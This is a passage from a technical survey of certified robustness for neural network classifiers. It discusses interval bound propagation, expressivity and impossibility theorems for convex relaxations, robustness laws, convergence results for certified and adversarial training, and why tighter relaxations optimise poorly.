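This construction settles the second premise for a finite training set, but the network is impractical. With 2 × 3,072 + 1 neurons per image, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images need about 307 million neurons. A new photograph far from every training image scores 0 for all ten classes, so the network can't classify it. It would be more useful to know whether a network can have these certificates and also classify new images.

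Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove a much more general result. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs and any tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every box of inputs match the function's true minimum and maximum on that box to within δ. So if IBP fails to certify an accurate, robust network, there is another network that computes nearly the same function and that IBP can certify. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to a broad family of other activation functions.

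Baader, Mirman and Vechev conclude that if training fails to find such a network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser was unsuccessful. This is correct, but even a very large architecture may be too small. Their construction cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and assembles each slice from bumps on a grid, which must be so fine that the function barely changes between neighbouring points. Even halving the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates gives 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, cells.

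Several impossibility theorems seem to point the other way. Besides the three-point result, there are limits for relaxations that treat each neuron separately, from Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, and for those that treat many neurons jointly, from Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. The theorems cover different networks and make different demands:

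| Source | Networks | Relaxation | Demand | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baader, Mirman and Vechev | ReLU, any size | Intervals | Bounds within δ on every box | Yes |
| Mirman and colleagues | ReLU, any finite size and shape | Intervals | Three points, every radius below D/2 | No |
| Mirman and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | Intervals | Many alternating points, one radius | No |
| Baader, Müller and colleagues | Any finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) | Any single-neuron | Exact bounds on every box | No |
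| Mao, Zhang and Vechev | All ReLU networks, as given | Multi-neuron | Exact bounds on one region | No |
| Mao, Zhang and Vechev | A rewritten copy of any one network | Multi-neuron | Exact bounds on one region | Yes |

The one-hidden-layer limit applies to networks that output exactly ±1 at points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. At radius α, no such network can have IBP certificates for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points or more, which is nine points at α = 0.5. Once a ReLU switches on, its output keeps growing, so after many ups and downs the network's output is a sum of large terms that nearly cancel, and IBP ignores the cancellation. Some one-hidden-layer networks are robust at these points, but IBP cannot prove it. The limit does not apply to the bumps above because a second hidden layer cuts each one off before the network adds them up.

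Baader, Müller and colleagues study the tightest relaxation that handles one ReLU at a time. If a ReLU's input lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive, this relaxation allows every output between the ReLU and the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Consider max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) with both inputs in [0, 1]. At x = y = 1 the ReLU's input is 0, but the relaxation allows an output of 0.5, so the upper bound is 1.5 when the true maximum is 1. They prove that no finite ReLU network that computes max has exact bounds on every box under this relaxation. This is surprising, since the maximum over a box is always at its upper corner. But a certificate doesn't need exact bounds, and an error of 0.5 doesn't prevent certification if the true margin is 2.

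Treating neurons jointly removes this error but leaves others. In an example from Mao, Zhang and Vechev, the first layer of a network can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never the point halfway between them, (1, 1). Every convex set that contains the first two points also contains (1, 1). If the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| − 0.5 from those outputs, the true minimum is 0.5, but a relaxation that handles one layer at a time gives a lower bound of at most −0.5. Rescaling the last layer can make the error arbitrarily large. The same happens with relaxations that span any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them.

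The positive result starts from a given network and a single input region. Appending a few neurons that clip the output to its true range leaves the output on that region unchanged and makes the bounds exact. However, this requires knowing the true range, which makes a verifier unnecessary. Clipping works even with interval bound propagation (IBP). If the true range is [a, b], IBP on b − ReLU(b − a − ReLU(f − a)) gives exactly [a, b]. The exactness theorems are hard because they require one network to have exact bounds on every box.

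The results are compatible because certified training has a much easier goal than the ones the impossibility theorems rule out. It needs only a positive lower bound, at one radius, on finitely many balls, and it can choose the weights. The three-point theorem only rules out success at all radii together, so for deep networks trained at a single radius, it is hard to accept Mirman and colleagues' suggestion that their theorems explain the gap between certified and standard accuracy. The multi-neuron limit matters more in practice for someone who has to verify a fixed network, because some robust examples will go uncertified unless the verifier also splits the problem into cases.

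The results above all assume exact real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any rounded target function, some floating-point network has exact interval bounds on every box within [−1, 1]ᵈ. Mirman and colleagues' continuity argument does not apply here because floating-point inputs are separate points. This theorem too establishes only that a network exists, and leaves open whether one of practical size would be enough.

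### How large the network must be

The bump network has about 2nd neurons for n images with d pixel values each. The best-known lower limit on size is also of order nd, though it concerns smoothness and not certificates directly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that, with high probability over the training data, every function f in a family with p adjustable parameters satisfies

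$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (f(x_i)-y_i)^2\le\sigma^2-\tau\ \Longrightarrow\ \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \widetilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right).$$

Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f in ℓ2 distance, and Ω̃ omits constant and logarithmic factors. For inputs of length about 1, a network with only n parameters must therefore have a slope of order √d somewhere. Keeping the slope from growing with d requires about nd parameters.

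The law rests on several assumptions. The labels must contain noise of variance σ² > 0, and f must fit them better than the noise level, by τ. (Without noise, a small smooth function might fit perfectly.) The parameters must be of moderate size, and small changes to them must change f only a little. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that the values of any function with Lipschitz constant L cluster around their average:

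$$\Pr\big[|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big]\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

Here c is a constant of the distribution. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres satisfy the inequality. The theorem also covers inputs drawn from a mixture of a moderate number of such distributions, even though the mixture may violate the inequality.

The proof uses the fact that a function with a small L is almost constant on such inputs, so the chance that one fixed function matches n random ±1 labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions. For at least one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law, that L must be at least about √(nd/p). For a network with ℓ layers, the bound becomes √(nd/(ℓp)).

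Others have examined these assumptions. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out that isoperimetry improves on a generic concentration bound only when L is below √(d/c). *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to other distributions. Bubeck and Sellke showed that the limit on parameter size is necessary for networks with three or more layers, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) treats the two-layer case without that limit.

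The law allows a smaller network to have every training example certified. Lip(f) is the steepest slope anywhere, and that slope may lie between the balls, where it does not prevent certification. For example, the network f₂ has slope 2.5 between the balls and is flat on the middle ball. The law constrains certificates most directly when they rely on one global Lipschitz constant, as Murray's do.

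Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, count parameters for the balls themselves. Their measure of difficulty is ρ = 2ε/D, the radius as a share of the largest one the data allow. To fit every possible data set of N points robustly in ℓ2 distance, an architecture needs at least

$$\Omega\!\left((\rho^2\min\{N,d\}+1)\,d+\min\Big\{\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\sqrt d\Big\}\sqrt N\right)$$

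parameters. When ρ is at most 1/(5N√d), robustness costs nothing extra: about √N parameters are enough, as they are for fitting the points alone. With CIFAR-10's N and d, though, that threshold is roughly 7 × 10⁻⁸. For ρ above 1/(5√d) their construction uses about Nd²ρ⁴ parameters, which leaves a wide gap between what is known to be necessary and what is known to be enough.

For ℓ∞ balls with ρ above 1/2, some data sets require at least min{N − 1, d} neurons in the first hidden layer. MNIST at ε = 0.3 has ρ ≈ 0.81, and the bound for a data set of its size and dimension is 784. This bound is for the worst arrangement of points, and real images may be much easier.

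Bubeck and Sellke tried to apply their law to real data and called the attempt highly speculative. They guessed that MNIST behaves as if it had 15 to 150 dimensions instead of 784, which gives nd between 10⁶ and 10⁷. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached 95% at about 3 × 10⁶. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, whereas the networks researchers had trained robustly by 2021 had 10⁸ to 10⁹. The comparison mixes ℓ2 with ℓ∞ and training error with accuracy on new images, so it is at best a rough guide to scale.

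Yang and colleagues' measurements bear more directly on training examples. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, withstood a 10-step PGD attack at ε = 0.031 on about 94% of its training images, against 47% of test images. If those training images really are robust, the network has enough capacity to be robust on most of its training set, and the main difficulty is with new images. But ten steps of PGD is a weak test, and a certificate requires a proof as well as robustness. None of the theorems shows whether a network of that size has weights for which a fast relaxation could prove the same 94% robust, or whether gradient descent would find them.

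## When training converges to certificates for every example

Gradient descent lowers the certified loss over the whole training set, but each certificate applies to a single example. The loss must fall below a specific threshold to guarantee that every example has a certificate.

### From a loss to individual certificates

With two classes and the logistic loss, example i contributes

$$\ell_i=\log\left(1+e^{-\underline m_i}\right),$$

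where m̲ᵢ is the proven lower bound on its margin. This equals log 2 ≈ 0.693 when the bound is zero and falls as the bound rises, so the example has a certificate exactly when ℓᵢ is below log 2. No contribution is negative. If the total over the training set is below log 2, each term is too, and every training example has a certificate.

Training programs usually report the average loss instead, which is much less informative. Nine examples with a loss of 0.02 and one with a loss of 0.82 average 0.1, yet the last has a lower bound of about −0.24 and no certificate. Ten examples with a loss of 0.6 have an average six times as high, but all are certified. For n examples, only an average below (log 2)/n guarantees a certificate for every example. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that threshold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. A higher average still limits the share of uncertified examples. Each has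 a loss of at least log 2, so their share is at most the average divided by log 2, or about 14% for an average of 0.1.

With K classes there are K − 1 differences to bound, the correct class's score minus each of the others. IBP computes a lower bound for every entry of this vector, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) sets out. Writing m̲ⱼ for the bound against class j, the certified loss of one example is

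$$\ell=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-\underline m_j}\Big).$$

If ℓ is below log 2, the sum is below 1, so every m̲ⱼ is positive and the example has a certificate. An example with a higher loss can also have one. With ten classes and every bound equal to 1, the loss is log(1 + 9/e) ≈ 1.46 and the certificate is valid. But an example with one bound at −0.01 and eight very large ones has a loss of only about 0.70 and no certificate. Between log 2 and log K, the loss alone therefore doesn't determine whether an example has a certificate. At log K or above (2.30 for ten classes), at least one bound is zero or negative.

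A conference poster by Wang and colleagues uses a picture of a dog as an example. The network gives "dog" a score of 6.03 and the runner-up, "cat", 1.36. Together with the other eight scores, these make the ordinary loss about 0.016. In the worst case the bounds allow, "dog" drops to 2.03 and "cat" rises to 4.36. The certified loss is then about 2.56, so the picture has no certificate even though the network classifies it with great confidence.

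### A convergence theorem for interval training

Wang and colleagues asked when IBP training brings the total below log 2. Their network has two classes, labelled y = ±1, and one hidden layer of h neurons:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt h}\sum_{r=1}^{h}a_r\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_r\cdot x).$$

Each output weight a_r is +1 or −1 at random and never changes. Training moves only the hidden weights w_r, which start as standard Gaussian noise. IBP's lower bound on the margin y·f(x) is

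$$\underline m=\frac{1}{\sqrt h}\Big[\sum_{y a_r=1}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_r\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w_r\|_1)-\sum_{y a_r=-1}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_r\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w_r\|_1)\Big],$$

where ‖w‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the weights. Neurons that raise the margin get their lowest possible output, and neurons that reduce it get their highest.

The theorem assumes first that pixel values lie between ε and 1 and that every image's length is at least some ξ > 0. Second, it assumes that no perturbed version of one training image is a multiple of a perturbed version of another. The second assumption is needed because the network has no bias terms, so halving an image's brightness halves the output and cannot change the predicted label. This assumption also rules out overlapping perturbation balls, even when the two images have the same label.

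Training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(m̲ᵢ)), which is how fast example i's loss falls as its bound rises. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is at least 1/2 exactly while the example is uncertified. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\underline m_i}{dt}=\sum_j H_{ij}\,p_j,\qquad H_{ij}=\sum_r\Big\langle\frac{\partial\underline m_i}{\partial w_r},\frac{\partial\underline m_j}{\partial w_r}\Big\rangle,$$

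and from this the total certified loss L satisfies

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=-\sum_{i,j}p_i H_{ij}\,p_j\ \le\ -\lambda_{\min}(H)\sum_i p_i^2.$$

H is called the Gram matrix. Its entry H_ij is positive if the weight change that raises example j's bound also raises example i's, and negative if that change lowers example i's bound. Suppose there are two examples, and H has 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it. If both examples have the same p, their effects on the weights cancel and neither bound moves, even if neither example has a certificate. At ε = 0, this case arises when the same image appears under both labels. The smallest eigenvalue of H is then 0. As long as the smallest eigenvalue stays positive, the effects cannot cancel completely and the loss keeps falling.

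At the start of training, the assumption about multiples makes λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of the expected Gram matrix, positive. In a wide network, the actual matrix starts close to the expected one and then changes mainly when a neuron's interval bound crosses zero, which switches its ReLU on or off. Few ReLUs switch if no neuron's weights move further than a distance R from their starting values, where R is proportional to λ₀/(d^1.5 n²) for n examples with d pixel values each. The actual matrix's smallest eigenvalue then stays above λ₀/2 with high probability. The factor 1/√h slows each neuron's movement, so the weights of a wider network stay within R for longer, in proportion to √h.

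Wang and colleagues conclude that the loss falls exponentially in the meantime:

$$L(t)\le e^{2L(0)}L(0)\,e^{-\lambda_0 t/2}.$$

This rate does not follow from their proof. One step requires the sum of the pᵢ² to be at least the sum of the pᵢ, but each pᵢ is below 1, so its square is smaller. With a single example and a constant H, the loss eventually falls only like 1/(Ht). The conclusion about certificates still holds, though. While any example is uncertified, its p is at least 1/2, so the loss falls at a rate of at least λ₀/8. Since the loss cannot go below zero, there must be a moment before time 8L(0)/λ₀ when every example has a certificate, provided the eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 until then.

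### Why a wider network is not always enough

In ordinary training, this kind of proof only needs a wide enough network, because the initial loss doesn't depend on the width and widening the network gives training more time to remove it. With IBP, the initial loss grows with the width. Each neuron's interval adds an error of order ε‖w_r‖₁/√h to the bound. These errors all lower the bound, so they accumulate instead of cancelling, and over h neurons they add up to about √h·dε per example. The available time and the extra loss both grow like √h, so above a certain ε there isn't enough time to remove the loss at any width.

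With q for the allowed probability of failure, the derivation gives

$$\varepsilon<\frac{C q^2\lambda_0^2}{d^{2.5}n^4},\qquad \sqrt h\ \ge\ \frac{C'\,d^{1.5}n^4}{C q^2\lambda_0^2-\varepsilon\,d^{2.5}n^4},$$

where C and C′ depend only on ξ. There is a second limit on ε, which is generally looser. (The theorem as printed in the paper has a plus sign in the denominator of the width condition. The derivation and the poster both have a minus sign, without which the required width would shrink as ε grows. The printed limit on ε also has n³ where the derivation gives n⁴.) As ε approaches its limit, the required width goes to infinity.

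These conditions are extreme. MNIST has about 11,400 training images of the digits 2 and 5, each with 784 pixels, and for these images λ₀ cannot be much above 400. If the constants are near 1, ε must be below 10⁻¹⁸, and the network needs more than 10³⁰ hidden neurons even as ε goes to zero.

Wang and colleagues trained networks on those two digits for 70 passes through the data, keeping ε fixed. IBP training ended with a higher training error than standard training at the same width. At ε = 0.04, the error was still clearly above zero with 80,000 hidden neurons, the most their graphics card could hold, though the plot's error axis is marked only up to 4%. At larger radii, with 2,000 and 5,000 neurons, the error rose to nearly 50%. A network that gives every image the same answer would have about that error, and it would be perfectly robust on the half it gets right.

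They describe these results as consistent with the theorem, which is true but a weak test, because the theorem's conditions fail at every width, even at ε = 0.001, the smallest radius they tried. The theorem therefore does not apply to any of the runs. The experiment does show that increasing the width did not make training succeed at ε = 0.04. They conjecture that λ₀ becomes very small at large perturbations, and note that most IBP training raises ε gradually from zero for stability.

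Nor does missing the conditions mean that training will fail. The conditions are sufficient, and the proof keeps the weights near their starting values only because that is how it controls H. Here is a case where training succeeds anyway. Take one training example, x = 0.5 with label +1, at ε = 0.3, and two hidden neurons with output weights +1 and −1, both starting at w = 1. The IBP bound is

$$\underline m=\frac{0.2\,w_1-0.8\,w_2}{\sqrt2},$$

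which starts at −0.42. Gradient flow raises w₁ and lowers w₂ four times as fast. When they reach about 1.18 and 0.29 the bound crosses zero, and the example has its certificate. By then w₂ has moved more than a thousand times further than the R in the proof allows.

Proving divergence takes a separate argument, which *FullCert* (2024) provides for a different kind of guarantee that is also called certified training. It assumes the training data may have been tampered with and computes an interval for every weight, so that the intervals cover all the networks that could have resulted. Each gradient step subtracts one interval from another, which adds their widths. The intervals start to diverge as soon as they contain the optimum. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) avoids this by computing exact bounds, which takes more computation. IBP training for robust inputs doesn't accumulate these errors from step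 to step, because its weights are ordinary numbers and it computes new intervals each time.

### Adversarial training converges to something else

The log 2 threshold also applies to the other losses, but its meaning differs for each. With two classes, a loss under attack above log 2 means the attack has found a counterexample. A true worst-case loss below log 2 means the network is robust at that image. Only a certified loss below log 2 comes with a proof. Adversarial training reduces only the loss under attack, which can be far below the other two.

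The convergence theorems for adversarial training have the same limitation. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that for any attack A, a sufficiently wide deep ReLU network reaches a point in training where

$$L_A(W_t)\ \le\ \min_{W\in B}L_*(W)+\eta.$$

L_A is the training loss under attack A, L\* is the true worst-case loss, B is a set of weights near the starting point and η is any chosen tolerance. The required width is polynomial in the input dimension and the number of layers, though the number of layers is raised to the 16th power. A can be any attack, including one that returns every image unchanged, in which case L_A is the ordinary loss and the theorem guarantees nothing about robustness. Gao and colleagues say that the guarantee is only as strong as the attack used in training, and they leave open whether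 it extends to other attacks.

The right-hand side of the inequality also has to be small for the theorem to be useful, which means that B must contain a robust network. For one type of network, Gao and colleagues showed that it does if the width is exponential in the input dimension. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, reduced this to a polynomial for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks, provided the training inputs are well separated. With all inputs scaled to length 1, s for the smallest ℓ2 distance between any two of them and ε for the ℓ2 radius, the width is polynomial in

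$$d\quad\text{and}\quad\Big(\frac n\eta\Big)^{1/\gamma},\qquad \gamma=s(s-2\varepsilon).$$

For random inputs s is about 1.22, so at ε = 1/20 the exponent 1/γ is about 0.73. If two inputs are only 0.2 apart, the exponent is 50. In a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, Zhang and colleagues found that few had a very close neighbour. They suggest leaving those few out of training and counting them as errors, so even this theorem may not cover some individual examples.

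Gao and colleagues state that their analysis extends to certified training. Wang and colleagues disagree, because the proof needs an actual perturbed input at each step and an IBP bound usually doesn't correspond to one. The initial IBP loss also grows with √h, which supports Wang and colleagues' objection. Any extension to IBP would have to deal with that growth, probably by limiting ε, and Gao and colleagues' theorem has no such limit.

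The gap can be very large. Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood the attack on most images but got no certificates. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) describes the same problem for networks that control machines. When training ignores the certified bounds, they end up far from the function being optimised, and a verifier then has to do a lot of extra work to tighten them.

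Longer adversarial training is not a safe remedy either. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), a study of very wide networks, contrasts two earlier results. The first is a proof that training for the right length of time reaches the most robust weights in a small region around the initial weights. The second, by Fu and Wang (2025), is that prolonged adversarial training eventually makes the network less robust.

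### Standard training can converge to a fragile network

Ordinary training can reach practically zero loss and still leave a counterexample close to almost every training example, even when a robust network of the same kind exists. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. They explain the idea with a small data set in which the i-th of d training inputs has √d in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. Half the inputs have label +1 and half −1. Compare two networks with one hidden neuron per example:

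$$N(x)=\sum_j y_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\tfrac{2}{d}x_j\cdot x-1\Big),\qquad N'(x)=\sum_j y_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\tfrac1d x_j\cdot x\Big).$$

Both N and N′ output exactly +1 or −1, correctly, at every training input. In N, the bias of −1 keeps each neuron switched off except near its own example, and changing a label takes an ℓ2 perturbation of at least √d/2. In N′, every neuron is exactly at its switching point for all the other examples. Adding 4/d times the sum of all the inputs labelled −1 to an input labelled +1 makes each of the d/2 opposing neurons output 4/d. Together they subtract 2, so the output goes from +1 to −1. This perturbation has length 2√2 ≈ 2.8 for any d, whereas N withstands any perturbation shorter than 14 when d = 784.

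Training favours networks like N′ because their weights are smaller. Once gradient flow classifies every example correctly, further training with the logistic or exponential loss makes the weights grow without limit, while their direction settles. Earlier work had shown that this direction satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge1\ \text{for every } i,$$

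which asks for the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. A large margin relative to the weights doesn't imply a large distance to the decision boundary.

Vardi and colleagues show that for nearly orthogonal inputs of length √d, every solution of those conditions is fragile. A single vector, added to or subtracted from each input, changes the label of every training example. If the number of examples is proportional to d and the inputs are close enough to orthogonal, the length of this vector stays bounded as d grows, whereas a robust network withstands perturbations of order √d. The result holds for any network width and any starting point from which training reaches zero loss. At radii between those two lengths, no verifier could certify the examples because counterexamples exist, so only different weights could make certification possible.

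The theorem applies only to small data sets, with at most about d/3 examples if the inputs are exactly orthogonal and roughly √d if they are random. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues used up to d^1.5 random inputs, for d between 100 and 1,000. They trained very close to convergence, until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, which required a learning rate that grew by a factor of 1.1 every 100 iterations. At least 92% of the examples ended up within 10% of the smallest margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the label of all of these. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

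*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies data in which each class consists of several clusters. Gradient descent made each neuron respond to an average of the cluster centres, which left the network open to perturbations against that average. A two-layer network trained to tell the individual clusters apart, instead of just the two classes, could provably reach optimal robustness. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) changes the activation function to a polynomial version of ReLU. For data from Gaussian clusters with centres at right angles, ordinary gradient flow then finds a classifier with the greatest ℓ2 robustness any accurate classifier could have, without training on adversarial examples. Standard training therefore produces fragile networks only for particular combinations of data, labels and architecture.

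Even where training heads for the most robust network, it may take very long to arrive. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed about the smallest case possible: two neurons and two training points, −1 with label −1 and 1 with label +1. The best decision boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. Gradient descent does converge to it, but for almost every starting point the remaining error shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps. The boundary lies at

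$$x^*(t)=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2},$$

where w and b are the two neurons' weights and biases. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the initial weights, and the denominator grows only logarithmically. In about 10% of the successful runs the constant is at least 1. Getting within 0.01 of the best boundary then takes a denominator of about 100, which means something like e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³ steps. Oddly, the usual initialisation sets the biases to zero, which puts the boundary at exactly 0. Training moves it away and then takes almost forever to bring it back.

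Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that this makes robust solutions practically unreachable, and that larger networks are unlikely to do better. That seems too pessimistic for a fixed radius. For one range of initial weights, they prove that from step 7/η onwards (η being the step size) the boundary is off by at least

$$\frac{1}{25+5\ln(1+4\eta t)},$$

which is about 0.024 at that step and smaller afterwards. This rules out robustness only at radii above roughly 0.976, when the largest possible is 1. Even if the numerator is 1, a denominator of 2 is enough for robustness at any radius below 0.5, and training reaches that quickly. The usual ε for CIFAR-10 is less than a third of the largest radius its training images allow.

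## Why certified training is hard to optimise

A tighter relaxation usually certifies more examples on a given network, so training with one ought to leave fewer examples uncertified. In practice it often leaves more. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five relaxations to find out why. The relaxations differ mainly in how they treat an unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input can be anything from a negative l to a positive u:

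- IBP allows any output from 0 to u and forgets which input produced it.
- hBox does the same for unstable ReLUs but tracks the rest of the network exactly.
- DeepZ keeps the output between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). Wong and Kolter's relaxation is equivalent.
- CROWN has the same upper line. Its lower line is either 0 or the ReLU's own input, whichever encloses less area.
- CROWN-IBP (R) uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final bounds.

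To measure tightness, Jovanović and colleagues took one ordinarily trained network, plotted the share of images each relaxation certified as the radius grew, and computed the area under the curve. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and certified them with the same one. The last two columns give certified accuracy in per cent, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous? | Sensitivity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
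|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Low | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Low | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | No | High | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | High | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | High | 70.2 | Out of memory |

IBP, the loosest, came first in five of their six combinations of data set and architecture, and lost the sixth by 0.7 points.

The comparison with hBox is the most telling, because hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network and so certifies every example that IBP does. The MNIST network that IBP training produced would score at least 86.8% under hBox, yet training with hBox itself found weights that score only 83.7%. On CIFAR-10 the gap is at least nine points. Jovanović and colleagues prove the general version: with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation would never certify fewer examples. So neither the architecture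 nor the proof method explains these missing certificates. Training failed to find weights that exist. (Some of the gap could also come from poor generalisation, since these are results on test images.)

### Cliffs and bumps in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties besides tightness. One is continuity, meaning that a tiny change to the weights changes the bound only slightly. A small variation on their example shows how CROWN violates it. Take the margin

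$$m(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+0.5,\qquad x\in[-1,1],$$

with a single trainable number w. For any w between −1 and 1 the true minimum is 0.5, and IBP finds it. The ReLU's input ranges over [w − 1, w + 1], which is more negative than positive when w is below zero and more positive than negative when w is above it. CROWN therefore switches its lower line from 0 to x + w as w passes zero, and its bound is

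$$\underline m(w)=\begin{cases}0.5 & w\le 0\\ w-0.5 & w>0.\end{cases}$$

The example is certified at w = 0 but not at w = 0.001, although its true margin is the same at both. The certified loss jumps from 0.47 to 0.97. Just above zero the bound has slope +1, so gradient descent increases w, and the example isn't certified again until w passes 0.5, even though decreasing w by 0.001 would restore the certificate.

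hBox has cliffs too. Shift the earlier toy network by w, so that its margin is ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w) + 0.6. As w rises towards 1, hBox's bound falls towards −1.4. At w = 1 both ReLUs are always on, hBox recognises that they cancel, and the bound is suddenly 0.6. The gradient just below that point leads away from it. The bounds of IBP and DeepZ, by contrast, are provably continuous in the weights.

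The other property is sensitivity. If every first-layer weight moves a distance δ along the gradient direction, each output bound becomes, piece by piece, a ratio of two polynomials in δ. Sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can reach. For IBP and hBox it is 1, so the bounds are piecewise linear. For DeepZ and CROWN the slope u/(u − l) is itself a ratio, and such ratios compound from layer to layer. With M neurons per layer and B hidden layers after the first, the degree can be as high as

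$$2\cdot 3^{B}M^{B+1},$$

which is 60,000 for two hidden layers of 100 neurons. A high degree allows many local optima where gradient descent can get stuck. But this is only an upper limit, and most of the terms may hardly matter in a real network. Jovanović and colleagues therefore also traced the bounds of MNIST networks as the weights moved. The predicted jumps appeared, most often for CROWN, and DeepZ's bounds were highly sensitive from early in training.

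The five relaxations differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which property harms training. A more controlled test in the same paper starts from IBP and loosens it. One version widens every interval by ω on both sides before each ReLU. The other versions widen it by an amount that follows a sawtooth between 0 and ω, which makes them always tighter but introduces jumps. At ω = 1, the continuous version certified 80.0% of MNIST images, compared with 81.8% for a version with few jumps and 57.0% for one with a thousand times as many. At ω = 2, the three figures were 73.4%, 78.3% and 11.3%. A network that classifies every digit as a one also gets 11.3%. The benefit of tighter intervals therefore outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but not from many.

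Repairing the tight relaxations directly did not work, as none of the modified versions beat IBP. Keeping CROWN's lower line fixed to stop the switching removed one kind of jump but introduced another, and a fully continuous variant was much looser.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, arrived at a similar explanation by a different route. Relaxations of this kind bound a score difference over the ball by a linear function with slope g, whose maximum in the ℓ∞ case is

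$$g\cdot x+\varepsilon\|g\|_1+b.$$

When the weights change, g changes too. Lee and colleagues prove a limit on how much the loss gradient can change between two steps, and this limit grows with the change in g. For IBP, g is always zero, so successive gradients differ less and gradient descent makes steadier progress. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the tighter methods started with lower losses than IBP, but those losses varied much more along the gradient direction, and the methods finished worse than IBP at ε = 8/255.

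IBP's advantage over tighter relaxations holds mostly at large radii, and at small radii the order reverses. On the smaller of Lee and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks, Wong and Kolter's relaxation certified 51.50% of test images at 2/255, against 44.61% for IBP, but at 8/255 it certified 26.98%, against 29.05%. Lee and colleagues' own method certified 50.58% at 2/255 and 30.30% at 8/255. It chooses the lower lines of unstable ReLUs by one gradient step towards a tighter bound, which also sets many of their slopes to zero, as IBP does. A variant with all these slopes at zero had a smooth loss but looser bounds, and did worse.

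### What interval training does to the weights

IBP training produces certificates because the network adapts to IBP's crude bound. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows what the network loses by adapting. It defines propagation tightness as the width of the smallest box containing the true outputs, divided by the width of IBP's box. Suppose two hidden neurons both equal x and the output is 3h₁ − 2h₂. The output equals x, with half-width ε, but IBP adds 3ε and 2ε to get 5ε, so the propagation tightness is 0.2. A network that computed x through a single neuron would have a tightness of 1.

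For two linear layers, IBP is exact on every box only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. If every hidden neuron connects to two inputs and two outputs, the network therefore cannot compute both the sum and the difference of the inputs with exact bounds. In a fully connected two-layer linear network with ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 input–output relationships can have freely chosen signs.

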